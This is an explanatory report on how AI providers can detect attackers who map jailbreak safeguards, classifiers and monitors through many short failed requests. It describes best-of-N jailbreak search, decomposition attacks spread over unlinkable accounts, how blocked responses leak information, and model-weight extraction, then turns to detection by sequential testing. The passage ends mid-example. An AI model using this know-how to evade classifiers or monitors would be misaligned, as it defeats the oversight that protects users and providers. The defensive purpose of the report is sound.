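# Detecting attackers who map AI safeguards through many short failed attempts

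## What probing is and why checks on single requests miss it

Probing means sending an AI service many short requests to learn how the model or the safeguards around it react. A safeguard is any component that blocks or flags harmful use of the model, including the model's own refusals. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so an attacker cannot inspect a model directly and can only send requests and study the answers. One answer reveals very little, but several hundred, including refusals, can show where the safeguards stop working.

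Suppose an account sends 300 requests in one afternoon, most of them a sentence or two long. The service refuses 240 and gives dull answers to the other 60, such as a definition, some general chemistry, or a request for clarification. A reviewer who opened any one of the 300 would find a correct refusal or a harmless answer and move on. Read in order, though, the requests are all versions of one forbidden question, each a little different from the last. Anthropic lists a technique of this type, best-of-N jailbreaking, among the attacks that become visible only across multiple requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and best-of-N jailbreaking involves sending hundreds of small variants of a prompt in case one works. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* notes that most defenses for language models inspect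 prompts and answers one at a time.

### How a hosted model is guarded

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards for its Astra model, describes three layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and offline detection, which analyzes records afterward. Anthropic uses much the same layers for its model Claude Fable 5 and also controls who gets access.

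With a trained refusal, the model itself writes that it will not help. A refusal classifier is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that decides whether to block a request or an answer. An input classifier reads the request, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that red-teamers, people who attack a system so that its owner can repair it, got past these separate checks with harmful requests scattered over harmless text and with answers in coded language that meant nothing without the question. The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Running one on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so the final system first screens everything with a classifier that uses very little compute and reads the model's internal activations.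 It sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In a month-long trial on the live traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

Log review happens too late to stop any particular answer, but it lets a human or automated reviewer compare many requests. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and can act against the whole account.

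The response a user sees depends on which layer blocked the request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three outcomes for software that calls its models: a classifier block arrives as a normal response marked as a refusal, a request that fails validation returns an error code, and a refusal by the model is plain text. An attacker can therefore often tell which layer blocked the request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier refusal can also name the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", with a short explanation. The refusal can come before any output or partway through an answer. Customers can have a refused request retried on another model, and the response then names the model that answered. In 2025, the same kind of refusal from Anthropic carried no explanation.

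OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an extra automated check can delay a response, which users may notice, before the answer either continues or does not appear. Other interventions are harder to notice. Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt when a classifier suspects spam or malware, and the user gets a different answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported an outcry over a plan to subtly degrade answers to prompts that seemed aimed at building rival frontier models. Anthropic now lists that area among its visible refusal categories.

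### Boundaries, campaigns and error rates

A classifier's decision boundary is the line between the inputs it allows and those it blocks. The developer chooses where to draw it. Anthropic deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests next to the harmful ones, and made that margin wider for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than for earlier models. The developer can also move the boundary later. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, after which biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests.

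A probe is one short request sent to learn how a safeguard or a model reacts. A campaign is everything one attacker sends towards one goal, through any number of accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, count an attacker's retries, filler requests, identities, time and money over the whole campaign. This is the sensible unit because an attacker who fails 99 times can still reach the goal on the next attempt.

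The detection rate is the share of attacks a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate users, requests or time windows it flags. Suppose a service has 10,000 legitimate accounts and 20 attacker accounts, and a detector flags 100 of the legitimate accounts and 18 of the attacker accounts. Its detection rate is 18/20, or 90%, and its false-positive rate is 100/10,000, or 1%. Even with rates this good, only 18 of the 118 flagged accounts, about 15%, belong to attackers, so banning all 118 would mostly ban legitimate customers.

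An error rate that is low per request can still mean regular errors for each account. If a classifier wrongly blocks one request in 2,000, a customer who sends 2,000 requests a week will have about one wrongly blocked each week, so a single refusal is very weak evidence against an account.

### Four aims and the traces they leave

People who probe a service want different things, and the logs look different accordingly.

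| Aim | What the attacker gains | Requests that fail | Trace in the logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locating a classifier's boundary | Knowledge of what passes | Many, mixed with successes | Near-identical requests with opposite outcomes |
| Jailbreak search | A prompt that gets past the safeguards | Most of them, if the safeguards are strong | One forbidden request in many wordings |
| Model extraction | A copy of the model's behavior, or part of its weights | Few | High volume and wide coverage, ordinary content |
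| Decomposition attack | A finished harmful task | Almost none, if the attacker is careful | Related harmless requests, perhaps in separate sessions or accounts |

Attackers usually probe for a safeguard's boundaries because knowing them makes other attacks easier. Sun and colleagues compared two simulated attackers on tasks split into harmless-looking parts. The one that followed a fixed plan succeeded 47.2% of the time, while the one that adjusted its choices based only on whether earlier requests had passed succeeded 99.4% of the time.

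Jailbreak search leaves the most evidence of the four when the safeguards are good. Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack their final system for an estimated 1,736 hours, in roughly 198,000 attempts. The red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. These figures give a rough idea of the scale, but they don't predict how much evidence one attacker would leave, because the attempts came from a group and not all the other attempts were blocked.

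The search can be short when safeguards are weaker. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested attack methods on fifty multiple-choice biology questions, chosen because well-guarded models refuse them, and allowed each method only twelve calls to the target model per question. The best jailbreak method got correct answers to 67.3% of the questions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 18.7% from GPT-5. A detector that counts failures will therefore work best where safeguards are already strong.

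Model extraction uses a model's answers to copy its behavior or recover part of its weights. The most familiar form is distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. An extractor needs answers, so most of the requests are ones the service would normally answer, and in documented campaigns they came through many accounts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists extraction through a model's public interface under model theft and repeated attempts to get around refusals under misuse, as separate threats to monitor. The separation is imperfect in practice because extraction can also produce refusals. For example, Anthropic refuses requests to reproduce a model's internal reasoning, which would be useful data for training a copy.

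A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that are each acceptable alone, and the attacker combines the answers elsewhere. Brown and colleagues cite applicants who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. These applicants asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. Brown and colleagues also cite the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT about things like the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

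How often the parts fail is less certain than the definition suggests. In the same experiments, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, so a fair number of failures would have appeared in the logs. However, a small, weak model split the tasks in those experiments. Sun and colleagues included a task in their study only if a check on single requests should allow every part. A defender has to plan for attackers who split tasks that well, and a detector that counts failures will miss them.

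### Why a better single-request classifier is not enough

When a task is split across requests, the information needed to judge it lies outside any single request. Sun and colleagues built 91 such tasks and collected 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces of functionality. If an attacker and an honest programmer send the same text, a classifier that reads only the text must allow both or block both, however it is trained. The same problem arises without deliberate splitting. Anthropic notes that much of the riskier security work, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it, differs from a crime only in who does it and with what authorization.

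Brown and colleagues' measurements support this argument. They tested Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, on single prompts from jailbreaks and from harmful tasks split into pieces. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a harmful prompt gets a higher risk score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. It reached 0.71 on the jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the pieces of split tasks. Training on examples of the attacks in the test raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76, but a deployed classifier will seldom have such examples, and even with them the pieces remained much harder to detect. *TwinGate* (2026), which proposes a defense with memory, cites benchmark results in which checks without history missed intent spread over harmless requests and also blocked legitimate work that took many steps.

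Jailbreak search is a different matter, because there the single request often does look bad. The trouble is repetition. If each attempt gets through with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a thousand, a thousand attempts succeed 63% of the time and three thousand 95% of the time. A classifier ten times better makes the attacker send ten times as many. (Real attempts are not independent. Variants of one failed idea tend to fail together, which helps the defender, while an attacker who learns from refusals improves with practice.)

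Better classifiers can discourage attackers by making the search for a weakness longer, but they don't stop everyone. Between the oldest and newest systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, high-risk vulnerabilities fell from 0.0187 to 0.0051 per thousand attempts, although the newest figure is based on a single discovery. An intermediate system held up in the paid red-teaming program, but experts outside the program later broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. A service can notice automated effort if it counts attempts. Better classifiers and counting therefore help each other, since a longer search leaves more attempts to count.

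Some services already use aggregate-level defenses, which base decisions on many requests together. OpenAI rates requests to GPT-5 by risk. A customer organization that repeatedly crosses the high thresholds gets errors and a warning, and loses access to the model if it continues, usually after seven days. An OpenAI help page for GPT-5.6 describes a milder step, in which a high volume of risky requests can trigger extra checks on everything an account sends. Anthropic applies safeguards over a retained window of usage to its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Stateful detection is a type of aggregate-level defense that stores past requests and checks each new one against them.

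OpenAI's two published rules count requests that a classifier has already rated as risky, so they miss whatever the classifier misses, including probing that uses only harmless-looking questions.

### The defender's steps

To judge requests together, a defender first estimates how much an attacker learns from each refusal, because that determines how many failures the service can safely ignore. The defender then counts failures and raises an alarm when they pass a threshold, much as network operators count failed connections to catch someone scanning their machines. Because counting misses attackers who seldom fail, the defender also compares new requests with old ones to find slight variations, and compares all traffic over a period with normal traffic to find a shift too faint to show in any single request.

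An attacker can weaken all these signals by opening more accounts, so the next step is linkage, which means finding evidence, such as shared payment or network details, that several accounts belong to one actor. Sometimes no such evidence exists. Sun and colleagues proved that if attackers can retry and can use accounts the service cannot connect, no rule based on the visible requests both stops them and keeps wrong blocks rare. It is better to know that limit before deciding how to respond. The response also needs care, because attackers can learn from every block, warning or delay. The last step is testing the defense against an adaptive attacker, who knows about it and changes behavior to get around it.

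## Estimating what an attacker can learn from failed attempts

A refusal teaches an attacker something only if the attacker could not have predicted it. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is what the toss of a fair coin reveals. An answer that can only be "allowed" or "blocked" carries at most one bit, and it carries a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the attacker expects a block with probability *p*, the answer carries on average

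*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. At *p* = 0.99 that is 0.08. Someone who sends blatantly forbidden requests and gets a refusal nearly every time therefore learns very little from each one. Requests close to the decision boundary, where the outcome could go either way, teach the most. So a log of mixed outcomes deserves more worry than an equally long log of nothing but refusals.

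The account that sent 300 requests in an afternoon received 240 refusals. If the attacker expected refusals about that often, each answer gave them 0.72 bits of information on average, and all 300 together gave at most 217 bits. The actual total would be much lower, because the requests were small variants of one question and the answer to one largely predicts the answer to the next.

More detailed answers raise the limit on what an attacker can learn from each attempt. An answer with *k* distinguishable outcomes can carry up to log₂ *k* bits. If a refusal names one of four policy areas, there are five outcomes including "allowed", and the limit is 2.3 bits. A whole-number risk score from 0 to 100 would raise it to 6.7 bits.

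The number of bits revealed by a safeguard's responses limits what an attacker can learn, but it doesn't measure the harm they can do. An attacker who wants one working prompt needs only a single "allowed" and may not care where the rest of the boundary lies.

### The cost of evading a refusal classifier

The theory of this problem began with spam. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who can send test messages to an account behind a filter and see which ones arrive. Each change to the ideal sales pitch makes it less effective, so every message *x* has a cost *a*(*x*). The filter's verdict *c*(*x*) is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost among the messages that get through:

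MAC = min *a*(*x*) over all *x* with *c*(*x*) = 0

The spammer succeeds by finding a message that gets through and costs at most *k* times this minimum. The number of test messages may grow only polynomially with the number of features, which are the properties the filter looks at, such as whether a word occurs. This limit rules out trying every combination of features.

Lowd and Meek proved that linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature and block a message when the total passes a threshold, are vulnerable in this sense. If features can take any numerical value, the spammer can get as close as desired to the smallest change that gets a message through. If features are yes-or-no, finding out whether a given feature ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. The spammer can still find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum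 number of changes, provided every change counts equally. Some other classifiers resist such attacks. For example, if a filter follows an arbitrary logical rule and allows only two messages, a spammer who knows one can find the other only by luck or by trying every possible message.

The researchers also ran the attack on two filters they had trained on 500,000 hand-labeled Hotmail messages. The median attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and on which words the simulated spammer could change, and the longest took almost 6.5 million. At the median, the resulting message was at most 17% worse for the spammer than the best possible one, by the paper's measure. These medians leave out the runs in which the spammer never found a usable starting point, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other. However, Lowd and Meek chose algorithms that were easy to analyze,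 and they note that a spammer with some knowledge of the field could need far fewer messages.

Their attack on linear filters with numerical features also recovers the filter's weights. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that an attacker can evade the filter without recovering the weights, and with fewer queries. Their result also covers a wider family of classifiers, in which either the blocked or the allowed inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes. When the blocked region is convex, the number of queries grows roughly as *L* + *D*√*L*, where *D* is the number of features and *L* is the number of times the attacker must halve the remaining uncertainty. For 1,000 features and 16 halvings, their bound is about 18,000 queries. Because mapping the boundary of a convex region is hard in general, this means an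 attacker can evade classifiers that nobody could copy efficiently.

The theory of copying a classifier comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, pointed out that any active-learning method that may make up its own examples is also an extraction attack, with the same number of queries. In the simplest case, the classifier is a single cut-off on a line. To be wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs, the learner needs on the order of 1/*ε* labels if the examples are drawn at random, but only on the order of log(1/*ε*) if they are well chosen. For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly a thousand labels against ten. The more successful of Sun and colleagues' simulated attackers gained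 from the same kind of feedback.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's type, can send any input, and gets back only a label. They also tested an obvious defense, randomly returning an occasional wrong label. Against a linear classifier at Amazon's prices, this raised the cost of extraction fortyfold, from $0.09 to $3.65, which is still too little to stop an attacker. Honest customers would also receive the wrong labels.

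Researchers dispute how far to trust the low query counts in this literature. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) cites reports of copying a neural network with about a thousand queries, and a version of BERT, an early language model, with about two thousand. It argues that these results come mostly from data the attackers already had, and that they drastically overstate the threat from the queries themselves. If that is right, an attacker without such data needs many more queries than the published figures suggest.

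None of these bounds gives a number of queries for a refusal classifier that guards a language model, because the input is free text, the attacker doesn't know the features, and nobody has shown that the blocked region is linear or convex in any useful sense. Nelson and colleagues also assume that the classifier never changes and always gives the same verdict on the same input. But Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier after launch, and a model's own refusals can vary from one try to the next. Lowd and Meek left both noise and retraining as open questions. The bounds also overstate the attacker's difficulty in one respect, since an attacker who understands language will do better than a generic algorithm that changes words without knowing what they mean. The theory does show that evasion takes far fewer queries than mapping, so a complicated boundary offers little protection by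 itself.

### The measured effort of jailbreak search

The best figures for current classifiers come from people paid to break them. Cunningham and colleagues ran red-teaming programs on four successive systems, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The table lists how many high-risk vulnerabilities participants found in each program. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack worked on most of the eight forbidden questions.

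| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts per discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

The trend is encouraging, but the last row is based on a single discovery. If attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the final system would run from one discovery in 36,000 attempts to one in 8 million, which overlaps the oldest system's interval of one in 31,000 to one in 100,000. In the newer systems' favor, the later programs paid more and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made the attackers more effective.

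The pattern is less clear when measured in hours. Four of the attacks on the oldest system answered all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each by their finders' estimates. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and the only one found in the final system took 30. No participant found an attack on the final system that answered all eight questions.

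Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the final system in 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. Cunningham and colleagues counted only attempts by participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused by the classifier, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. The classifier must therefore have refused at least 9,900 of the attempts, and the true number may be many times higher. Even 9,900 refusals would be hard to overlook if they came from a few accounts.

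These averages over whole programs don't show how the chance of success grows between the hundredth attempt and the ten-thousandth. Attempts are not independent, so assuming a steady rise would be risky. The number of attempts needed also depends heavily on the target. Brown and colleagues usually needed no more than twelve calls per question against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about four orders of magnitude fewer than the 198,000 attempts behind the one discovery in the final system. However, the two studies used different questions and standards of success.

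An attacker who gets past the classifier may also get a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that two jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker who can't tell whether an answer is right has to send more requests to check it, and those requests also end up in the log.

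*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* reports that Davies and colleagues (2026) used automated search to beat even the strongest defenses that judge one interaction at a time, and that they call for adding batch-level monitoring.

### What a monitor gives away

A monitor that only records sends nothing back to the attacker, so a single request reveals nothing about it. The two-stage design of Cunningham and colleagues partly shares this property. Judging by their trial on live traffic, only about one in 110 of the exchanges that reach the second stage would end in a visible refusal. An attacker can't distinguish the other 109 from ordinary traffic, provided the second check adds no noticeable delay. OpenAI's extra checks can cause a delay, and a delay that occurs only on risky requests reveals which requests the monitor flagged.

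A monitor must eventually trigger some action, such as a warning or a suspension, and the attacker then gets one answer about a whole history of requests. If one request out of 1,000 triggered the action, finding out which one takes up to ten more bits, since log₂ 1,000 is about 10. If a pattern triggered it, there is no single request to find. Each clean test of the monitor also requires a new account, so the attacker needs one account per bit, whereas a refusal classifier reveals one bit per request. How much protection this offers depends on how easily the attacker can get new accounts and whether the provider can connect them.

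The theory offers little help with silent monitors. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the verdict on every query, though they acknowledge that this doesn't always hold in practice. Lowd and Meek asked what an attacker could learn from observation alone and left the question open. None of the studies in this section measured what attackers learn from a silent monitor, so the estimate of at most one bit per account is based only on the design. The estimate also fails when the information leaks some other way, such as when the provider publishes the rule.

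### How much of a model's weights can leak

Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and a campaign to extract them may contain no failed requests at all.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could copy a small model with a few thousand queries or fewer. The researchers trained models on the Amazon and BigML services and then attacked them from outside. Copying two logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, took 650 and 1,485 queries. Copying two decision trees, which reach an answer through simple tests, took 1,150 and 4,013. The slowest attack lasted 35 minutes, and every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs the researchers tried. The attacks were easy because the services returned a precise confidence value with each label. When the researchers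 used labels alone, their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, but for some types of model this took up to 100 times as many queries.

The exact methods that researchers later developed for small neural networks don't carry over to large language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists the reasons. Language models take words as input, and an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount the way they can change a number. The models also use different internal functions, contain components the methods can't handle, such as attention layers, are far larger, and return only rounded outputs.

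Carlini and colleagues nevertheless recovered the last layer only, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, they obtained this layer from two older models, ada for $4 with fewer than 20 million queries and babbage for $12 with fewer than 40 million. The copy was almost exact, except for a mixing of the internal coordinates that can't be determined from the outputs. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the width, which is the number of values in the internal state, for $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would have cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not try, to keep the weights secure. Width is a clue to a model's total size, which OpenAI had kept secret. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the layer itself.

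Two options in the public interface reduced the number of requests the attack needed. One returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. With both, Carlini and colleagues could recover four of the model's internal scores per request, each to a precision of 23 bits. Without the probabilities, they needed 3.7 requests to recover one score at 18 bits. Hiding the probabilities therefore increased the number of requests but did not stop the attack, much as in 2016. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

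The position in 2025 was less favorable to attackers. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated the cost and computation needed to resolve most of the ambiguity left in the last layer. At September 2025 prices, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, the smallest model OpenAI offered, and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights and gpt-4-turbo's prices, they would cost more than $16 million. The attacker would then have to do a calculation that grows with the sixth power of the model's width, so doubling the width multiplies the work by 64. Extrapolating from small cases on 64 processors, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would take thousands of years for the 70-billion-weight model, but they offer the figure only as a rough guide and can't rule out a faster method.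 By 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to token probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

All of this concerns a small part of the model. The last layer of Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, has about 1.05 billion weights (a width of 8,192 times a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens), or 1.5% of the model's 70 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to earlier layers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey from March 2026, still lists only partial reconstruction for large production models.

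The amount of information in the weights is also an obstacle. Stored compactly at 4 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 280 billion bits. An attacker who received only one-bit answers would need at least that many requests to recover them, unless regularities in the weights allowed a shortcut. Full text answers carry more information, which lowers this minimum, but no known method recovers exact weights on that scale from ordinary text.

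The distance may shrink, because two papers from August 2026 address obstacles on Carlini and colleagues' list. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* addresses attention layers, and *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* addresses smooth internal functions. Researchers also still disagree about how the required effort grows when an attacker sees only labels, as the title of *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) suggests.

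An attacker who only wants the model's abilities doesn't need its weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) separates attacks that imitate a model's behavior from attacks that recover its parameters. The distillation campaigns that providers have reported use imitation. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) note that an attacker's individual requests often look like other users' requests, but together they shift the overall mix of traffic.

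### Requests, failures and traces by target

Few of these studies recorded how many requests failed, so some entries in that column follow from how the attack works.

| Target | What attackers have learned | Order of magnitude of requests | Share that fail | Trace left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam filter (Lowd and Meek) | A message that passes at close to the lowest cost | 10⁴ to 10⁵ at the median | Not reported | Many versions of one message, with mixed verdicts |
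| Refusal classifiers for Claude models (Cunningham and colleagues) | A prompt that gets most of a set of forbidden questions answered | 10⁵ per discovery | More than 5% | Repeated attempts at the same few questions |
| Silent monitor | At most one bit per account, by argument | Not measured | None visibly | Suspended or abandoned accounts |
| Small hosted models (Tramèr and colleagues) | A complete copy | 10³ with confidence values, up to 100 times more without | None need fail | A burst of ordinary predictions |
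| Behavior of a small language model (*Beyond Labeling Oracles*) | An approximate copy | 10³ reported, but disputed | Few or none | Ordinary requests that together shift the mix of traffic |
| Last layer of a production language model (Carlini and colleagues) | The layer up to an unknown mixing, or only its width | 10⁶ to 10⁷, and an estimated 10⁸ for the whole layer of gpt-3.5-turbo | None need fail | Enormous volume with unusual interface settings |
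| All weights of a production language model | Only parts so far | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

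## Counting failed attempts and setting the alarm threshold

Network operators faced a similar problem long before AI services existed. An attacker who wants to break into a network first has to find out which machines are on it and what services they run. Attackers usually do this by trying one address after another, which operators call scanning. Many addresses are unused, so many attempts fail. Legitimate visitors get addresses from links, directories or settings files, so most of their connections succeed. A source whose connections keep failing is therefore probably scanning.

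### Fixed counts

*How Attackers Learn Your Network Before They Attack It* (Sharma, 2026) describes a small detector called Simple Scan, which runs on the network monitor Zeek and counts only failed connections. It raises an alarm when an outside source has failed to reach 25 different combinations of machine and port (the number that identifies a service on a machine). The threshold is 250 for machines inside the network, which fail more often for harmless reasons. The detector discards its record of a source after 15 inactive minutes.

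Operators can also tell Simple Scan which of their addresses are unused. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact those, so once a source has tried three of them, its limit drops from 25 failures to 10. Sharma argues that even a single attempt to contact an address where nothing has ever existed is suspicious. On an AI service, the nearest equivalent is a refusal that honest users almost never receive, and it should count more than a refusal on a subject where the classifier often blocks harmless questions.

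A fixed limit on failed attempts is easy to understand and uses few resources, but it is hard to set because a low limit flags ordinary users who fail a few times by chance, while a high one misses attackers who probe slowly. It also ignores successes, so it treats a source with 25 failures in 30 attempts the same as one with 25 failures in 30,000.

### The threshold random walk

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, replaced the fixed count with a test that weighs failed connections against successful ones. They used connection records from two research laboratories in Berkeley, California. LBL had 131,836 addresses, about 4% of them in use, and ICSI had 512, with 42% in use.

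The number of failures did not separate scanners well from other visitors. Catching most of the known attackers would have required a limit well below the 20 addresses that both laboratories used, which would also have flagged many sources whose intent was unknown. The proportion of failures worked much better. About 99.5% of the known attackers at LBL reached no active machine, partly because a firewall blocked the services they wanted. Nearly all the remaining sources had either no failures or only failures.

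The test compares two hypotheses about a source: that it is benign, or that it is a scanner. Let *θ*₀ be the probability that a benign source's attempt succeeds, and *θ*₁ the same probability for a scanner. The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of the observed outcomes if the source is a scanner, divided by their probability if it is benign. It starts at 1 and changes whenever the source tries a new address:

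- after a success, multiply Λ by *θ*₁/*θ*₀
- after a failure, multiply Λ by (1 − *θ*₁)/(1 − *θ*₀)

Repeated attempts on the same address don't count. The detector flags the source as a scanner if Λ reaches an upper threshold and accepts it as benign if Λ falls to a lower one. Until then, it waits for the next attempt. The method is called the threshold random walk because the logarithm of Λ moves up and down in steps.

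The statistician Abraham Wald had worked out in the 1940s where to put the thresholds. If *β* is the detection rate the operator wants and *α* the false-positive rate the operator will tolerate, then

upper threshold = *β*/*α*, lower threshold = (1 − *β*)/(1 − *α*)

Any sequence of outcomes that reaches the upper threshold is at least *β*/*α* times as probable for a scanner as for a benign source, so the probability of flagging a scanner is also at least *β*/*α* times the probability of flagging a benign source. Since no probability exceeds 1, the false-positive rate can't exceed *α*/*β*.

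*Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) lists the standard settings as *θ*₀ = 0.8, *θ*₁ = 0.2, *α* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.99. Each failure then multiplies Λ by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each success divides it by 4. The upper threshold is 0.99/0.01 = 99. Three straight failures bring Λ to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256 and sets off the alarm. The alarm comes when failures outnumber successes by four, so a source that fails twice, succeeds once and then fails three times sets it off at the sixth attempt. Because Λ jumps from 64 to 256, overshooting the threshold of 99, the actual false-positive rate under these assumptions is about 0.4%, lower than the 1% set by *α*.

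The two success rates don't affect the thresholds, but they do affect how long the test takes. For a scanner, the expected number of attempts is approximately

[*β* ln(*β*/*α*) + (1 − *β*) ln((1 − *β*)/(1 − *α*))] / [*θ*₁ ln(*θ*₁/*θ*₀) + (1 − *θ*₁) ln((1 − *θ*₁)/(1 − *θ*₀))]

The numerator is the average distance the walk has to cover, and the denominator is the average step. With the standard settings, this gives 5.4 attempts. The formula ignores how far the last step overshoots the threshold, and counting in whole steps gives 6.6. If scanners succeeded 40% of the time instead of 20%, the formula would give 11.8, because they would behave more like everyone else.

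#### Results on real traffic

Jung and colleagues replayed a day of records from each laboratory. They compared their method with Bro's own rule, set to flag a source after it tried 20 different addresses, and with Snort, another detector, which flagged a source that tried five addresses within 60 seconds. The table gives the results for LBL. "Suspected scanners" are sources that no existing tool had identified but that failed on more than 80% of the machines they tried.

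| | Threshold random walk | Bro | Snort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known scanners flagged (of 121) | 121 | 121 | 63 |
| Suspected scanners flagged (of 692) | 659 | 0 | 28 |
| Benign sources flagged (of 2,811) | 30 | 0 | 57 |
| Average number of addresses tried before the alarm | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

The new method was as reliable as Bro on known scanners and about five times as fast. Its false-positive rate was 1.1%, close to the intended 1%. At ICSI, it flagged none of the 96 benign sources.

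The result for suspected scanners is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers defined suspects by their high proportion of failures, then tested a method that detects a high proportion of failures, which they admit is nearly circular. They also left out every source that tried fewer than four addresses, because the test needs at least four attempts to classify a source. Only 692 of the 54,921 suspects at LBL, about 1.3%, tried enough addresses to be in the table. The test quickly classifies sources that keep trying, but most suspects stopped before it could classify them.

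Of the original 33 false positives at LBL, 29 were web crawlers, which do explore sites, or proxies, which pass on many users' traffic under one address. AI services have close equivalents. A company may send requests from thousands of its customers through one account, and a safety researcher may send forbidden requests on purpose.

The false-positive rate was much higher on later networks. When Alsaleh and van Oorschot ran the test on newer records from two sites, between 19% and 50% of the sources it flagged were benign. Laptops and home machines now joined and left the network, so honest visitors often tried to reach a service that had gone offline since the day before. The researchers kept a list of recently available services and stopped counting failed attempts to reach them, which removed 77% of the false positives at one site and 29% at the other.

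A provider creates the same problem when it changes its own safeguards. When Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, a refusal on biology revealed very little about the person asking. A detector that counts refusals therefore needs a separate estimate of the benign refusal rate for each policy area, updated after every retraining.

### Why refusals are harder to count

A provider can apply the same test to refusals. As an invented example, suppose a service refuses 2% of legitimate users' requests and 60% of a prober's. Each refusal then multiplies Λ by 0.60/0.02 = 30, and each allowed request multiplies it by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41. With the thresholds unchanged, one refusal brings Λ to 30, and a second in a row brings it to 900, which raises an alarm.

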